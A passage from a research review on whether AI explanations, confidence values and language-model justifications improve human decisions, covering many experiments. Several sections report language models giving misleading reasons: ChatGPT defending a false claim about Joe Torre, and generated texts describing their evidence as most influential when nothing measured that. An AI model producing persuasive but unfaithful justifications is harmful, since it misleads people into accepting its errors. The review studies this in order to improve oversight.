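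On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight. Someone who accepted one more correct recommendation and one more wrong one would have the same total accuracy, but their agreement with correct recommendations would rise by 2.4 percentage points and the share of errors they caught would fall by 12.5 points. Making people slightly more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong, can therefore leave total accuracy unchanged while making them noticeably worse at catching mistakes.

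The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people with explanations did 5% better than people with confidence values alone. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

#### Arguing for both answers

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less one-sided. One version highlighted the words supporting each of the AI's top two answers, in different colours. In a pilot study, this did less to increase over-reliance, but it also helped less when the AI was right. They then designed an adaptive version that explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and argued for both answers when it was low. For the reviews, they set the cutoff at the AI's median confidence, about 89%.

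The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less when it was unsure, as intended, but did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence values alone on any task (p = .31 for beer, .28 for books and .87 for the LSAT).

One likely reason is that the confidence value had already singled out the answers that contained most of the errors. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 with higher confidence and 18 of the 25 with lower confidence, so people already had a reason to doubt seven of its eight mistakes. An explanation could add something only by exposing the one high-confidence error or by helping people identify which seven of the 25 low-confidence answers were wrong.

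Poor explanations might have been the cause, so the researchers also tested hand-made ones. For the reviews, one researcher picked out a short, convincing phrase for each answer. For the LSAT, where no automatic method gave reasonable results, they condensed the explanations in a preparation book and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong options. These written arguments are justifications rather than explanations of the model. On the reviews, the hand-picked adaptive highlights did not do significantly better than LIME's (p = .19 for beer, .43 for books).

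However, participants were more likely to call the AI's assistance useful when it included explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert's adaptive highlights did so, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence values. The figures were 65% and 49% on books, and 63% and 45% on the LSAT.

Few people used the explanations as researchers had hoped, to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Of these, 29 said they used them to skim the text and 17 to check the AI's reasoning. One of the 17 became cautious because the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times".

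#### Without a confidence value

The strong baseline cannot be the whole reason for the null result, because explanations have also failed to help people who started with only a bare recommendation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 300 people to work alone, with an AI's prediction, or with its prediction and an explanation in the form of an anchor rule. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and half predicted people's incomes from census data. Everyone judged 50 cases and received feedback after each one.

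On the income task, the AI was about 84% accurate and its predictions made people more accurate. Adding the rules made no significant difference (p = .28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was only about 69% accurate, neither kind of assistance helped significantly. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI assistance did better than the AI they were using. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a small benefit from the rules.

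### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis can detect effects that are too small for a single experiment to detect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks and compared separate groups of people. "XAI" stands for explainable AI. The effects are in standard deviations, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis.

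| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
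| The same, counterfactuals and anchor rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The 0.52 is mostly the effect of receiving a recommendation, while the 0.09 is closer to the added effect of the explanation. That added effect is small. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point, or about one extra correct decision in 110.

Even that may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. Haag rated each study's risk based on problems such as unclear randomisation, participants excluded after being assigned to a group, and selective reporting. In the low-risk studies, the effect was 0.05 and not significant. Leaving out only the high-risk studies reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, which narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

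Haag combined studies in which the comparison group saw only a recommendation with studies in which it also saw a confidence value. Some of the 0.09 may therefore be a benefit that a confidence value alone would have provided. Unlike Bansal and colleagues' design, the average does not isolate what explanations add to a recommendation with a confidence value.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), the smaller study that Haag extends, pooled nine articles. It found an effect of 0.59 for explained AI compared with no AI, and 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) compared with AI without explanations. It has a similar problem because it counts confidence values as a form of explanation, so its "explained AI" covers both the confidence and explanation stages.

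In Haag's analysis, feature attribution was the only kind of explanation with a significant benefit of its own, but the kinds did not differ significantly from one another (p = .49). The best kind may depend on the task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations increased over-reliance without improving decisions. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people achieve complementary performance. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each kind let people apply their own intuitions about the answer, the features and the AI's limits.

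### Whether people need feedback to learn from explanations

One reply to these disappointing results is that most experiments don't let people learn how useful an explanation is. A loan officer who never finds out which applicants repaid can't discover that the model tends to be wrong when it relies heavily on job tenure. With feedback, the officer might notice the pattern and start to treat a large weight on job tenure in the chart as a warning.

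Berger and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. They measured synergy, the difference in performance between people working with AI and the better of the two alone. Only ten of the 74 articles included conditions with feedback on the right answers.

| Studies with explanations | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
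| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI tended to do better together, but the interval includes zero and the estimate comes from only 24 results, compared with 148 without feedback. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

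However, the comparison is between different studies, and none of them randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks, better-matched AIs or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded characteristics.

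Synergy does not isolate the explanation's contribution either, because it measures the performance of the whole arrangement. Berger and colleagues list seven tasks that combined feedback with explanations, four of which come from articles by Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues found synergy on all three of their tasks, but they also found it with confidence values and no explanations. A likely reason for the synergy is that they matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every case, but their explanations, which took the form of rules, still had no significant benefit. Feedback was therefore not enough to make explanations useful in either study.

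Learning could still matter over a longer period. Most of the studies reported only average accuracy, which would hide any improvement in later cases. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign both feedback and explanations and check whether, late in the experiment, explanations help people who receive feedback more than people who don't. A bank could run such an experiment with past loan applications whose outcomes it already knows, without waiting years for new borrowers to repay.

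### When checking costs less than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a different account of the null results, based on effort. They argue that people choose, not necessarily consciously, between solving a task themselves, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. Accepting takes the least effort but risks error. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking take much less effort than solving the task.

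If an AI is right with probability *a* and a correct answer is worth *V*, checking its answer can gain at most (1 − *a*) × *V* on average. With a reward of 10 cents, that is 2 cents per case for an AI that is 80% accurate and half a cent for one that is 95% accurate. People therefore have less reason to check as the AI improves, unless the stakes rise or checking becomes easier.

The account would explain why highlights did so little for the beer reviews. A person has to read the whole review to check whether the highlighted words represent it, and by then they have done the task. With the heatmaps in the RAVEN experiments, people still had to solve the puzzle themselves, and the heatmaps also failed to raise accuracy.

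#### Mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could catch the error by following it instead of searching the maze.

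In the first study, 340 people saw either the suggested exit alone or the exit with the path. The path made no difference to over-reliance on small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes. It reduced over-reliance on 50 by 50 mazes, which took much more work to solve, and an exploratory analysis found that accuracy also rose on these mazes.

In further studies the researchers varied how hard the explanation was to check. They made checking harder by writing the path out as "left, up, right, up" and easier by changing the line's colour after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer.

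These results show that over-reliance is not inevitable, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. People could easily confirm that the exit was right by checking that no walls crossed the path, whereas a list of the features that influenced a loan model does not show whether the applicant will repay. In the terms used here, the path is as much a justification of the answer as an explanation of the AI, and it was useful because it let people check the answer.

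Factors other than the effort of checking also matter. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected errors in short texts. Some saw only an AI's suggestion, while others also saw a full or partial explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even though an incomplete explanation should make checking harder than a full one. The researchers reasoned that a gap in the explanation would make people think about the rest.

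#### Decisions that are hard because the answer is unclear

A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one answer that anyone can verify. Many professional decisions are hard because even experts can disagree about the answer. For example, a borderline loan file takes no longer to read than a clear one, but two experienced officers might reach different decisions.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) studied this second kind of difficulty with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw the words that LIME highlighted as evidence for or against that answer. The AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies that counted. Nobody saw its confidence or learned the right answers.

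The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (*s* − 0.2) / 0.8.

Here *s* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people spread evenly over the five professions, which makes *s* 0.2. The 14 biographies used to test over-reliance ranged in difficulty from 0.10 to 0.66.

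On the easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers (p = .039 for the change with difficulty). Accuracy followed a similar pattern, but the change with difficulty was not significant (p = .118). Even with highlights, and even on the easy biographies, people were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation than when they worked alone.

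Explanations helped people with hard mazes but with easy biographies. Both results make sense if an explanation is useful only to someone who can tell whether it supports the answer. A person who already thinks that a biography describes a professor can see that the highlighted words are weak evidence for "surgeon", but someone torn between the two has nothing to compare the highlights with. If we considered only the effort of checking, we would not have predicted the benefit on easy biographies, because people could answer almost as quickly as they could check. The researchers had not expected it either.

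This is discouraging for the borderline loan, where the officer most needs help. However, the experiment covered only one task and one kind of explanation, and people might have treated the unclear cases differently if they had seen the AI's confidence.

#### Loans and job applications

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which participants saw explanations and confidence values together. In one, 146 people decided on loan applications, and in the other, 96 people screened job applicants. Some saw which features had influenced the AI's output for the applicant they were judging, while others saw broader rules or a summary of how the model worked. The AI's confidence was high on some cases and low on others.

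When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, and explaining the individual case instead of giving the broader information multiplied them by 1.46. Someone who would otherwise get half of these cases right would get about 74% right with high confidence, or 59% with the case-level explanation. But because the AI was right in all of these cases, anything that made people agree with it would have raised their accuracy. Confident cases may also have been easier to judge.

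Cases where the AI was wrong and unsure are a better test of whether explanations help people reject bad answers. In these cases, the effect depended on participants' need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Low scorers copied the AI's mistakes less often when they saw case-level explanations than when they saw the broader information, while high scorers copied them more often. Under the effort account, we would expect the opposite, since people who enjoy thinking should find checking less of a burden. Cau and Spano suggest that high scorers may instead have thought of ways to make sense of the AI's wrong answer.

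This reversal rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = .041), so a bank should not use personality tests to decide what its loan officers see on screen. The reanalysis also left out anyone who saw no explanation, so it only compares explanations with each other. It can't show whether a loan officer who already has the AI's confidence value would decide better if a chart were added.

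## What written justifications add

A written justification, such as the paragraph about repayments in the loan example, supports the recommendation with reasons the officer can check against the file. But a fluent paragraph can also persuade an officer who checks nothing, even when the recommendation is wrong.

### How a language model writes its reasons

A language model produces reasons the way it produces any other text, one token at a time, with each token depending on the text so far. The order of the answer and the reasons therefore matters. If the model first answers "Reject", it then writes the kind of reasons that usually follow that answer. If the designer asks for step-by-step reasoning first, known as a chain of thought, the steps can influence the answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, point out that the assessment and the reasons come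 from the same process of predicting text. They describe the reasons as plausible narratives that fit the output, rather than insight into the model's workings.

A model can also argue for whichever answer it is given. If asked to defend approval, it could write that the applicant would still have about $1,900 a month after repayments and has held the same job for six years. Both statements are true, and the officer can check them, but the model chose them because it was told to defend approval.

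Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT do this with factual claims. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees manager, ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. When asked why the claim was true, ChatGPT wrote that Torre ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. When asked why the claim was false, it correctly wrote that he ranked fifth.

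Researchers call a text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find the text coherent) and utility (whether it helps them), and notes that a readable, persuasive text can still misrepresent the model's decision process. Researchers have not settled on how to measure faithfulness, and part of the thesis examines whether existing measures are reliable for chains of thought.

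A language model's reasons can be only loosely connected to its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assessed GPT-4's diagnoses and its reasons separately. When the model gave a diagnosis with brief comments, or a ranked list of five diagnoses, some of its wrong diagnoses came with correct reasons, so those diagnoses cannot simply have followed from the reasons given. This never happened when the model reasoned step by step, but a match between steps and answer doesn't prove that the steps produced the answer.

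The other study shows how easily a justification can be mistaken for an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked a model to justify its verdict on a claim by citing or summarising documents. Every text began by describing its contents as "the parts of the evidence with the most impact" on the verdict, although nothing in the procedure measured impact.

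Designers can tie the text more closely to the model by measuring what influenced the output and having a language model describe the measurements in prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Martens and colleagues did this with SHAP values, and that general users found the resulting stories more convincing than the original output in 93% of cases. The stories tended to improve people's understanding of the model but did not change how often people agreed with it.

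### Logic questions

The clearest gain from written justifications comes from the third experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty students with backgrounds in science and engineering, 20 in each group, answered ten hard LSAT questions each and were paid for every correct answer. ChatGPT-5 supplied the recommendations, and the researchers chose the questions so that six recommendations were right and four were wrong.

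| What students saw | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Recommendation and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Recommendation and expert-written reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Recommendation and model-written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's reasons were significantly more accurate than every other group, and the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Out of 200 decisions, they got 48 more right than the recommendation-only group, 32 by accepting more correct recommendations and 16 by correcting more errors. Because they did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, their advantage does not depend on how many errors the researchers included.

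Even so, the students failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong recommendations. If they accepted correct recommendations and corrected wrong ones at the same rates with a more accurate AI, they would stop outperforming it once it was right about 81% of the time.

Readers can check an argument about an LSAT question without outside knowledge. Suppose a shop's sales rose after it put up a new sign, and the question is which fact would most weaken the conclusion that the sign raised sales. The AI recommends "The sign was expensive", with the justification that the cost cancels out the benefit. A careful reader can see that the cost has no bearing on whether the sign raised sales, and that "A competitor closed the same week" is relevant. Following the argument also takes less work than constructing it.

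The researchers suggest a related reason why written rationales helped on the LSAT questions but brought no significant gain on their RAVEN puzzles. The LSAT questions and rationales were both text, but the RAVEN rationales described shapes, so readers had to translate the words back into pictures.

The prompts also differed. For RAVEN, the researchers asked the model to explain its best choice. For the LSAT, they asked it to comment on all four options in a sentence or two each, and they showed the output unedited, so a student who doubted the recommended option could read notes on the other three. This wider coverage may have contributed as much to the gain as the use of language did. The two experiments also used different models, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

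In this study, expert-written reasons raised accuracy by seven points over the recommendation alone, far less than the model's own reasons did. Both sets of reasons concerned the same questions, so ease of checking cannot explain the difference. The expert-written reasons came from Bansal and colleagues' study, where they had shown no significant benefit over a confidence value alone.

With 20 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, though a 24-point difference in accuracy is unlikely to be chance. The evidence on error recovery is weaker because it rests on only four wrong recommendations, so one badly argued text could have changed the rate a lot. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. If we treat each decision as independent, the difference between 38 corrections with the model's reasons and 22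 with the recommendation alone is probably real, but the difference between 38 and 29, the number with expert reasons, could easily be chance.

No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show what the recommendation itself contributed. Written reasons did better than probabilities, but those probabilities were numbers the model gave when asked how confident it was, and they were often very high even for wrong answers. Written reasons might not do better than a confidence value that separates right answers from wrong ones.

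### Factual claims

Si and colleagues' experiment is older and used GPT-3.5, but it shows what can happen when readers have little to check the reasons against. Eighty online participants, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims as true or false. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people. ChatGPT received the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs with each claim and was right 78% of the time, compared with 59.5% without them.

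| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| The Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's answer and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| Answer, reasons and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Reasons for "true" and reasons for "false" | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with ChatGPT's answer and reasons scored 74%, and people with the paragraphs scored 73%. The first group took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently did not notice the errors. If these rates held for other models, people would be more accurate with the reasons than with the paragraphs once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time, but its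 errors would still be harder to catch.

The few readers who caught an error often did so from the text alone. In about 41% of these cases, they noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, it rejected a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave the same two places itself. This check works only when the model makes an obvious slip, and more fluent models may make fewer.

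No group saw ChatGPT's answer without its reasons, so the experiment does not isolate the justification's added effect. A "false" without reasons would probably have caused some of the harm on the claims ChatGPT got wrong.

#### Reasons for each answer

The last row of the table shows a contrastive justification, which presents the case for each answer and leaves the choice to the reader. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) recommends this approach because a model defending one answer tends to select facts that support that answer.

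Compared with a single set of reasons, the two-sided version raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's single answer was wrong, and lowered it from 87% to 73% where the answer was right. Both changes were significant. The gain outweighs the loss only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, but ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. The two-sided version was also no better than the Wikipedia paragraphs on either set of claims.

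Participants mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing, which works only if the true side is easier to argue. The Torre claim shows how this can fail. A reader who doesn't know Torre's ranking sees "third" in one text and "fifth" in the other, both attributed to Wikipedia. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to argue its assigned side, so both texts reached the same conclusion. Participants reasonably took this as a sign that the other side had no case.

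### Reasons for the doubt

Warren and colleagues tried explaining the AI's uncertainty instead of its verdict. If two documents conflict, a text about the uncertainty would point out the conflict, whereas a text about the verdict might quote only the document that supports it. To produce the uncertainty texts, the researchers first identified passages in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict and that influence the model's certainty, then had the model describe the effect of those passages. The uncertainty texts are therefore closer to explanations than the verdict texts are.

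The 208 participants each saw eight claims with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the uncertainty, and the third saw the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Text shown with the verdict and certainty | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
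|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of text did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict (p = .164), and its effect did not depend on whether the verdict was right. The three groups used a right verdict or declined a wrong one 69%, 68% and 70% of the time. Participants nevertheless rated both kinds of reasons as more helpful than the restatement.

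This is a stricter test of justifications than the LSAT study because the comparison group already had a confidence value. That group also had the documents, and 83% of its members opened all of them, compared with 57% of people given verdict reasons and 55% of people given uncertainty reasons. The justifications apparently replaced some of the document reading without making the choices better or worse.

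The null result doesn't rule out a small effect, because the researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized one. Some participants found the uncertainty texts confusing, and a clearer version might work better. The choice participants faced was also unusual, because "do more research" avoids deciding whether the claim is true. The researchers adopted it after asking early volunteers for a true-or-false answer and finding that they concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI.

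### Screening new ideas

Lane and colleagues studied this question outside the laboratory, at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In their study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 applications to a global health challenge should go on to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each application and identified the criteria behind each failure. Screeners worked without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and written reasons.

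With either kind of AI assistance, screeners were nine percentage points more likely to fail an application. They followed the AI's recommendations on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, 12 percentage points more often when it gave written reasons. The reasons made no difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. Experts and community screeners responded alike.

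Later versions of the work assess the quality of these decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone, but that adding reasons brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. The 2026 version, Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports instead that only bare recommendations improved decisions. People given reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and so turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

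The researchers attribute this to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects a flawed recommendation. These overrides are similar to error recovery, except that the panel's opinion determines what counts as an error. Nobody yet knows whether the rejected ideas would have succeeded, and a panel may have its own bias against unusual proposals. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) nonetheless concludes from the experiment that withholding the reasons is the cleanest design for screening.

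### Whether the reader can check the steps

One account that would reconcile most of these results is that a justification helps when readers can check its steps against something they have, such as the question on the screen, a document or their own knowledge. When they can't, they would judge the justification only by how convincing it sounds, and it would make them follow the AI whether the AI is right or wrong.

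The screening experiment supports this account with a comparison inside a single study. The AI's written reasons persuaded screeners on subjective criteria, which the application could not settle, but not on objective criteria, which it often could. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's fact-based recommendations to reject were more likely to override them, especially when the AI gave written reasons. However, screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to look for grounds to object.

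DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an experiment in which lay people and primary care physicians saw skin images with an AI's diagnosis, sometimes accompanied by reasons written by a language model. When the diagnosis was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone and by 21.1% with reasons. When the diagnosis was right, it helped them more with reasons than without. Everyone could see the image, but lay people have little idea which features of a lesion matter. Physicians were much harder to mislead, as the account predicts, but they gained no significant accuracy from the reasons. Being able to check a text may therefore protect people from being misled by it without making it useful to them.

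*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) found a benefit for lay people, using a much simpler text. In the 2019 experiment, 4,302 online workers each judged whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some saw a simple model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in the strict sense, the words the prediction was based on, such as "normal" and "clear".

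The researchers compared majority votes among three workers. On sentences that an unaided group had got wrong, showing the words raised accuracy from 76.4% to 88.9% when the model was right and from 25% to 50% when it was wrong. Checking was easy because a reader needs no medical training to see that "left" or "canal" is a poor reason to call a finding abnormal. Where the unaided group had been right, the words made no significant difference. Majority votes magnify differences between individuals. The results on the model's confidence are also inconsistent, because the abstract reports a larger benefit when confidence was high, but the regression table shows a significant benefit only when it was low.

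Spitzer and colleagues tested GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning on 101 US radiologists, who should be well placed to check medical reasoning. The radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions, and were 7.2 percentage points more accurate with the step-by-step reasoning than with GPT-4's standard answer. This result is hard to interpret because part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. When the researchers kept only cases on which the model's diagnosis and reasons were equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. It also did not clearly help radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the standard answer.

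Some results fit the account poorly. Warren and colleagues' participants could check every reason against the documents, yet the reasons did not improve their choices. The documents may already have given them everything the reasons could add. If so, a justification has to make checking easier to be useful. That would agree with the maze experiments, where a highlighted path helped only when it saved a lot of work. The LSAT result is harder to explain, because readers could check the expert-written reasons as easily as the model's but gained much less from them.

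Si and colleagues came closest to testing the account directly, by giving one group ChatGPT's reasons and another the same reasons with the Wikipedia paragraphs. Adding the paragraphs raised accuracy on ChatGPT's errors from 35% to 43%, but with 16 people in each group the difference was not significant. It also raised the time per claim from one minute to 2.7. People who had only the paragraphs did better still on those claims, at 54%, although that difference could also be chance.

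A fuller test would show everyone the AI's recommendation and confidence, then randomly assign who also sees the reasons and, separately, who has the source material. A bank could run it on old loan files, giving some officers the whole file and others a one-line summary. If the account is right, the paragraph about repayments would help officers with the whole file reject wrong recommendations, but make officers with only the summary more likely to accept them.

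## Showing evidence without a recommendation

Designers add confidence values, explanations and justifications partly to stop people from following wrong recommendations. These additions have often done little to prevent this, possibly because the recommendation itself affects how people read the evidence. A loan officer who has already seen "Reject" may read the file for reasons to reject, and a chart or paragraph supporting that answer gives them more reasons. The alternative is to show the officer evidence without a recommendation.

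### Miller's two advisers

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for showing evidence without a recommendation by comparing two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, three preferred Bluster. Yet most decision aids work like Bluster. Miller argues that this makes people fixate on one option and takes away their control over which options to examine. He calls the Prudence approach evaluative AI.

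Miller's example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses. The system highlights the three most plausible without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding count in favour of that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. The system still has some influence, because a doctor may never look at a diagnosis it has filtered out.

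The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. An explanation that only supports the AI's answer gives people little help in finding evidence against it.

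Evaluative AI takes more effort to use, and Miller concedes that people prefer to avoid effort. People may also ignore the evidence, as many already ignore explanations. Miller therefore recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. These might include a large business loan, but not thousands of routine card applications.

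Hiding the recommendation can also deprive people of good advice. If an AI is right 95% of the time, people who see only its evidence have to work out the answer themselves, and they will sometimes get it wrong when the AI was right. Whether the design improves decisions therefore depends on how many of the AI's errors people avoid and how many of its correct answers they miss.

### A first test with house prices

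Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measured both. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age, location and quality of construction. The AI's evidence took the form of a weight for each feature:

weight of evidence for an answer = log (probability of the feature if the answer is right / probability if it is wrong).

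The ratio is the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. In the earlier loan example, the missed payments doubled the odds of default and six years in one job cut them to a third, so their weights in favour of default are log 2 (0.69) and log ⅓ (−1.10). The total is −0.41, which favours repayment. When all the answers are equally likely to begin with, the model recommends the one with the highest total, so a person can recover the hidden recommendation by adding up the weights. These weights are explanations in the strict sense, because they describe how the model assesses the case.

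Each participant judged 12 houses, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was right on six.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence about it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.295 |
| Evidence about all three prices, recommendation hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.267 |

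The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave their answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and the group with evidence about all three prices did significantly better than the other two. It also took no longer, although the main objection to this approach is that it takes more time. But even this group was overconfident, because it scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by stating 50% confidence in every answer.

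Just removing the recommendation did not improve decisions. People who saw evidence about one unnamed price often couldn't tell what the evidence supported, so they relied on the features of the house instead. Lai and Tan had likewise found only a small gain from highlighting words without showing an answer.

The recommendation would produce more correct decisions than the three-price display if the AI were right more than about 76% of the time. This estimate assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one, and that people would behave the same way with a better AI. Nobody in the experiment saw a confidence value. Showing one might have discouraged people from following wrong recommendations without hiding the correct ones.

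Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and some counted strongly against a high one. In a follow-up study where people explained their choices, everyone shown this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checker

Weights like these come from the model, but an AI can also gather evidence from outside sources, which a person can judge without knowing anything about the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this approach. The task was to judge whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, such as a statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. The 1,918 sentences came from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and the correct answer for each was the majority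 view of three trained fact-checkers.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations written by people. It checks a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web repeatedly for evidence that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant passages and quotes them word for word.
4. It explains what the quotations show about each claim and rates the claim.
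5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

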